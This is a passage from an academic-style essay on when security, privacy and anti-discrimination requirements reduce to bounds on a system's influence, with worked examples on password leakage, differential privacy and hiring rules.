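This is consistent with Dwork and Naor's proof that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal, which was to keep the factor at 1. For a system without randomness, M is the number of different outputs it can produce. If an office publishes the average height to the nearest inch and 20 answers are possible, M is 20, and someone who had a 5% chance of guessing Terry Gross's height may become certain of it. The limit on association is a system property, but keeping it near 1 means publishing almost nothing.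 Similarly, keeping the cap on added harm near zero means changing almost no decisions.

An analyst who doesn't vary everything the system reads can miss a leak. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two people must change their one-letter passwords. Each old password is equally likely to be A, B or C. The first person may choose any of the three letters, including the old one, while the second must choose a different letter. Somebody then looks over each person's shoulder and sees one letter that isn't the new password.

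If the new password is the only secret, the attacker rules out one letter and has two left in both cases. But suppose each person still uses the old password for Twitter. The first person chose the new password independently of the old one, so the attacker still has a 1 in 3 chance of guessing the Twitter password. The second person's new password had to differ from the old one, so the letter that the attacker ruled out for the new password is the old password with probability 1/2, and each of the other two has probability 1/4.

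The program that changes the password contains no reference to Twitter. An analyst would still find the leak by varying the old password, because the second program uses it. M for that input is 1.5, the factor of increase from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Four conditions

A world-level requirement reduces to an influence bound if it meets four conditions. Each has failed in at least one of the eight cases:

- The requirement is a comparison with a stated baseline. "No cars collide" has no baseline, so no bound on a traffic-light controller's influence can guarantee it.
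- What varies is an input to the system, and it reaches the outcome only through the system's outputs. Dangerous knowledge breaks this condition, because a user can learn the same fact from a video or a textbook. So do impact penalties, in which what varies is whether the agent acts at all. An AI agent can break it too, if a false claim in an email leads the user to request a payment.
- The model of the system includes every channel through which information can leave. The seL4 proof leaves out timing, and so did the models of the British passport.
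- The bound still holds, or weakens at a known and acceptable rate, when people use the system repeatedly. Near access-freeness breaks this condition, because a user can collect a poem one character at a time.

When all four conditions hold, the equivalence gives the exact bound the system must meet. That bound may still be too strict to be practical. For example, published statistics can satisfy all four conditions, but the Census Bureau chose an epsilon of 19.61 because a much lower one would have made its tables less accurate.

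A customer can sometimes make an unprovable requirement provable by rewording it. For example, "nobody can track the traveller" can become "reusing the passport makes him no easier to track than carrying a new one each time". The customer then has to decide whether the reworded requirement is still worth having.

### How influence accumulates

A bound of zero stays zero however many times the system is used. If changing the secret has no effect on any output, even when people react to earlier outputs, then any number of outputs reveals nothing about the secret. Other bounds usually grow with use. If each use can multiply a probability by up to c, n uses with fresh randomness can multiply it by up to cⁿ.

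Suppose a researcher asks the same person the embarrassing question 11 times, and the person tosses new coins each time. A single report is right 75% of the time, but the majority of 11 reports is right 96.6% of the time. The limit for a single sequence of reports rises from 3 to 3¹¹, or 177,147. The person can prevent both increases by tossing the coins once and repeating the same report.

A system can also keep a leak small without noise. Mestel studied deterministic systems with finitely many states, similar to Goguen and Meseguer's machines, in which a secret user and an observer act over many steps. He measured the leak in bits as log₂ M, where M is the number of different records the observer could end up with under a fixed strategy. The leak therefore depends on how quickly M grows over those steps.

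For example, suppose the secret user can set off an alarm once. After 1,000 steps, the alarm has gone off at one of the steps or not at all, so the observer has one of 1,001 possible records, which carries about 10 bits. After a million steps, the record carries about 20 bits. But if the secret user can turn a light on or off at every step, there are 2^1000 possible records after 1,000 steps, which is 1,000 bits.

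Mestel proved that the leak from every such system grows in proportion to either the logarithm of the number of steps or the number itself, and that an efficient algorithm can find out which. He regards logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. That is a sensible way to find the worst leaks, but a leak that grows logarithmically can still do harm, since 10 bits would be enough to reveal one of the passwords in Alvim and colleagues' example. He left open how to calculate the growth for systems that behave randomly.

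### Discrimination

Discrimination is a good test of the four conditions because none of the eight cases concerned it and US employment law recognises two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Datta and colleagues argue that, at its core, disparate treatment is about influence and disparate impact is about association.

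Suppose an employer's program hires every applicant with at least five years' experience and ignores sex. Changing "female" to "male" on an application never changes the decision, so the influence of that entry is zero. Now suppose the employer uses the program in two towns:

| | Men with five years' experience | Women with five years' experience | Women's hiring rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
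| Town A | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Town B | 40% | 36% | 0.9 |

US regulators use an "80 percent rule" to look for disparate impact. If the ratio of two groups' selection rates falls below 0.8, they may ask the employer to explain the difference. Datta and colleagues showed that the rule has the same mathematical form as differential privacy, with a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. But the rule compares groups as they are in the population, whereas differential privacy compares a program's behavior before and after someone changes an input. The same program can therefore fail the rule in one town and pass it in another with a different population.

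The two kinds of discrimination coincide if the protected characteristic is unrelated to everything else on the application. In a town where equal shares of men and women had five years' experience, the program would hire equal shares of each. Similarly, differential privacy also limits association when people's records are unrelated.

Dwork and Naor's impossibility result has a counterpart for disparate impact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a program hires 50 of each. The group made up of all the men and the 50 rejected women contains both sexes, but everyone hired from it is a man. Datta and colleagues proved that such a group exists for any program that hires some but not all of the men and some of the women. They accept that the group is contrived, but its existence means that a rule about disparate impact can't require equal hiring rates in every possible group and has to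 specify which groups count.

The conditions give the right answer for disparate impact. The requirement compares different people, who differ in experience and much else besides sex. Sex therefore affects the hiring decision through more than the entry on the form, and testing the program alone can't show whether an employer meets the requirement.

Disparate treatment does reduce if the law is concerned with the entry on the form, but the other conditions still matter. A tester who checks only hiring decisions will miss a program that hires men and women equally but offers the women lower salaries. An employer could also delete the entry and use a proxy, such as a first name or membership of a women's sports club. The employer would then still be treating women worse, even though the deleted entry had no influence.

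Blocking one influence can strengthen another. Datta and colleagues cite research in which withholding applicants' criminal records appeared to lead employers to use race as a substitute. Withholding the records limited their influence but not the influence of anything else.

The law also considers things an influence bound leaves out. Proving disparate treatment normally involves the employer's motive, and a plaintiff has to show what happened to her in particular. Some uses of a protected characteristic are lawful, such as a gym hiring only women to work in its women's locker room. A practice with a disparate impact can be lawful if the business needs it. Datta and colleagues therefore claim to capture only the core of each idea.

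### Safety and security

The requirements that reduce to influence bounds are not exactly the security requirements. *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992) distinguishes safety from security in a way that makes it seem plausible that security requirements always reduce and safety requirements never do. It bases the distinction on causal structure and the kind of harm. The failure of a safety-critical system can itself cause harm, as when a controller turns two conflicting lights green, whereas the failure of a security-critical system gives somebody else the means to do harm. The paper also associates safety with absolute harm, such as a death, and security with relative harm, such as a competitor gaining an advantage.

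Influence bounds are so common in security partly because of how the harm is caused. If another person does the harm, the system contributes only what it gives that person, such as a fact or a chance to act. An engineer can limit that contribution without predicting how the person will use it. If the system does the harm itself, the engineer has to know which of its actions are harmful.

But the two distinctions don't match. Fault containment in an aircraft is a safety requirement, and it reduces to an influence bound because its baseline is a set of separate computers. "Nobody learns the diagnosis" is a security requirement, and it doesn't reduce, because a nurse may find a printout. The word "relative" also has a different meaning in each distinction. Relative harm, as Burns and his colleagues use the term, leaves a company worse off relative to its competitors, whereas a relative requirement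 compares two possible courses of events.

Suppose a construction company stores a sealed bid for a contract on a shared computer. The company might want to require that its rival not win the contract. This requirement concerns a relative harm in their sense, but no property of the computer can guarantee it, because the rival may offer a better price. Requiring that the rival be no more likely to win than if the file had contained different figures is also too strong, because the customer will eventually open the bid and compare prices. The company can require that the figures in the file make no difference to what the rival bids, as long as nobody opens the bid before the deadline and the rival could learn the figures only from the file.
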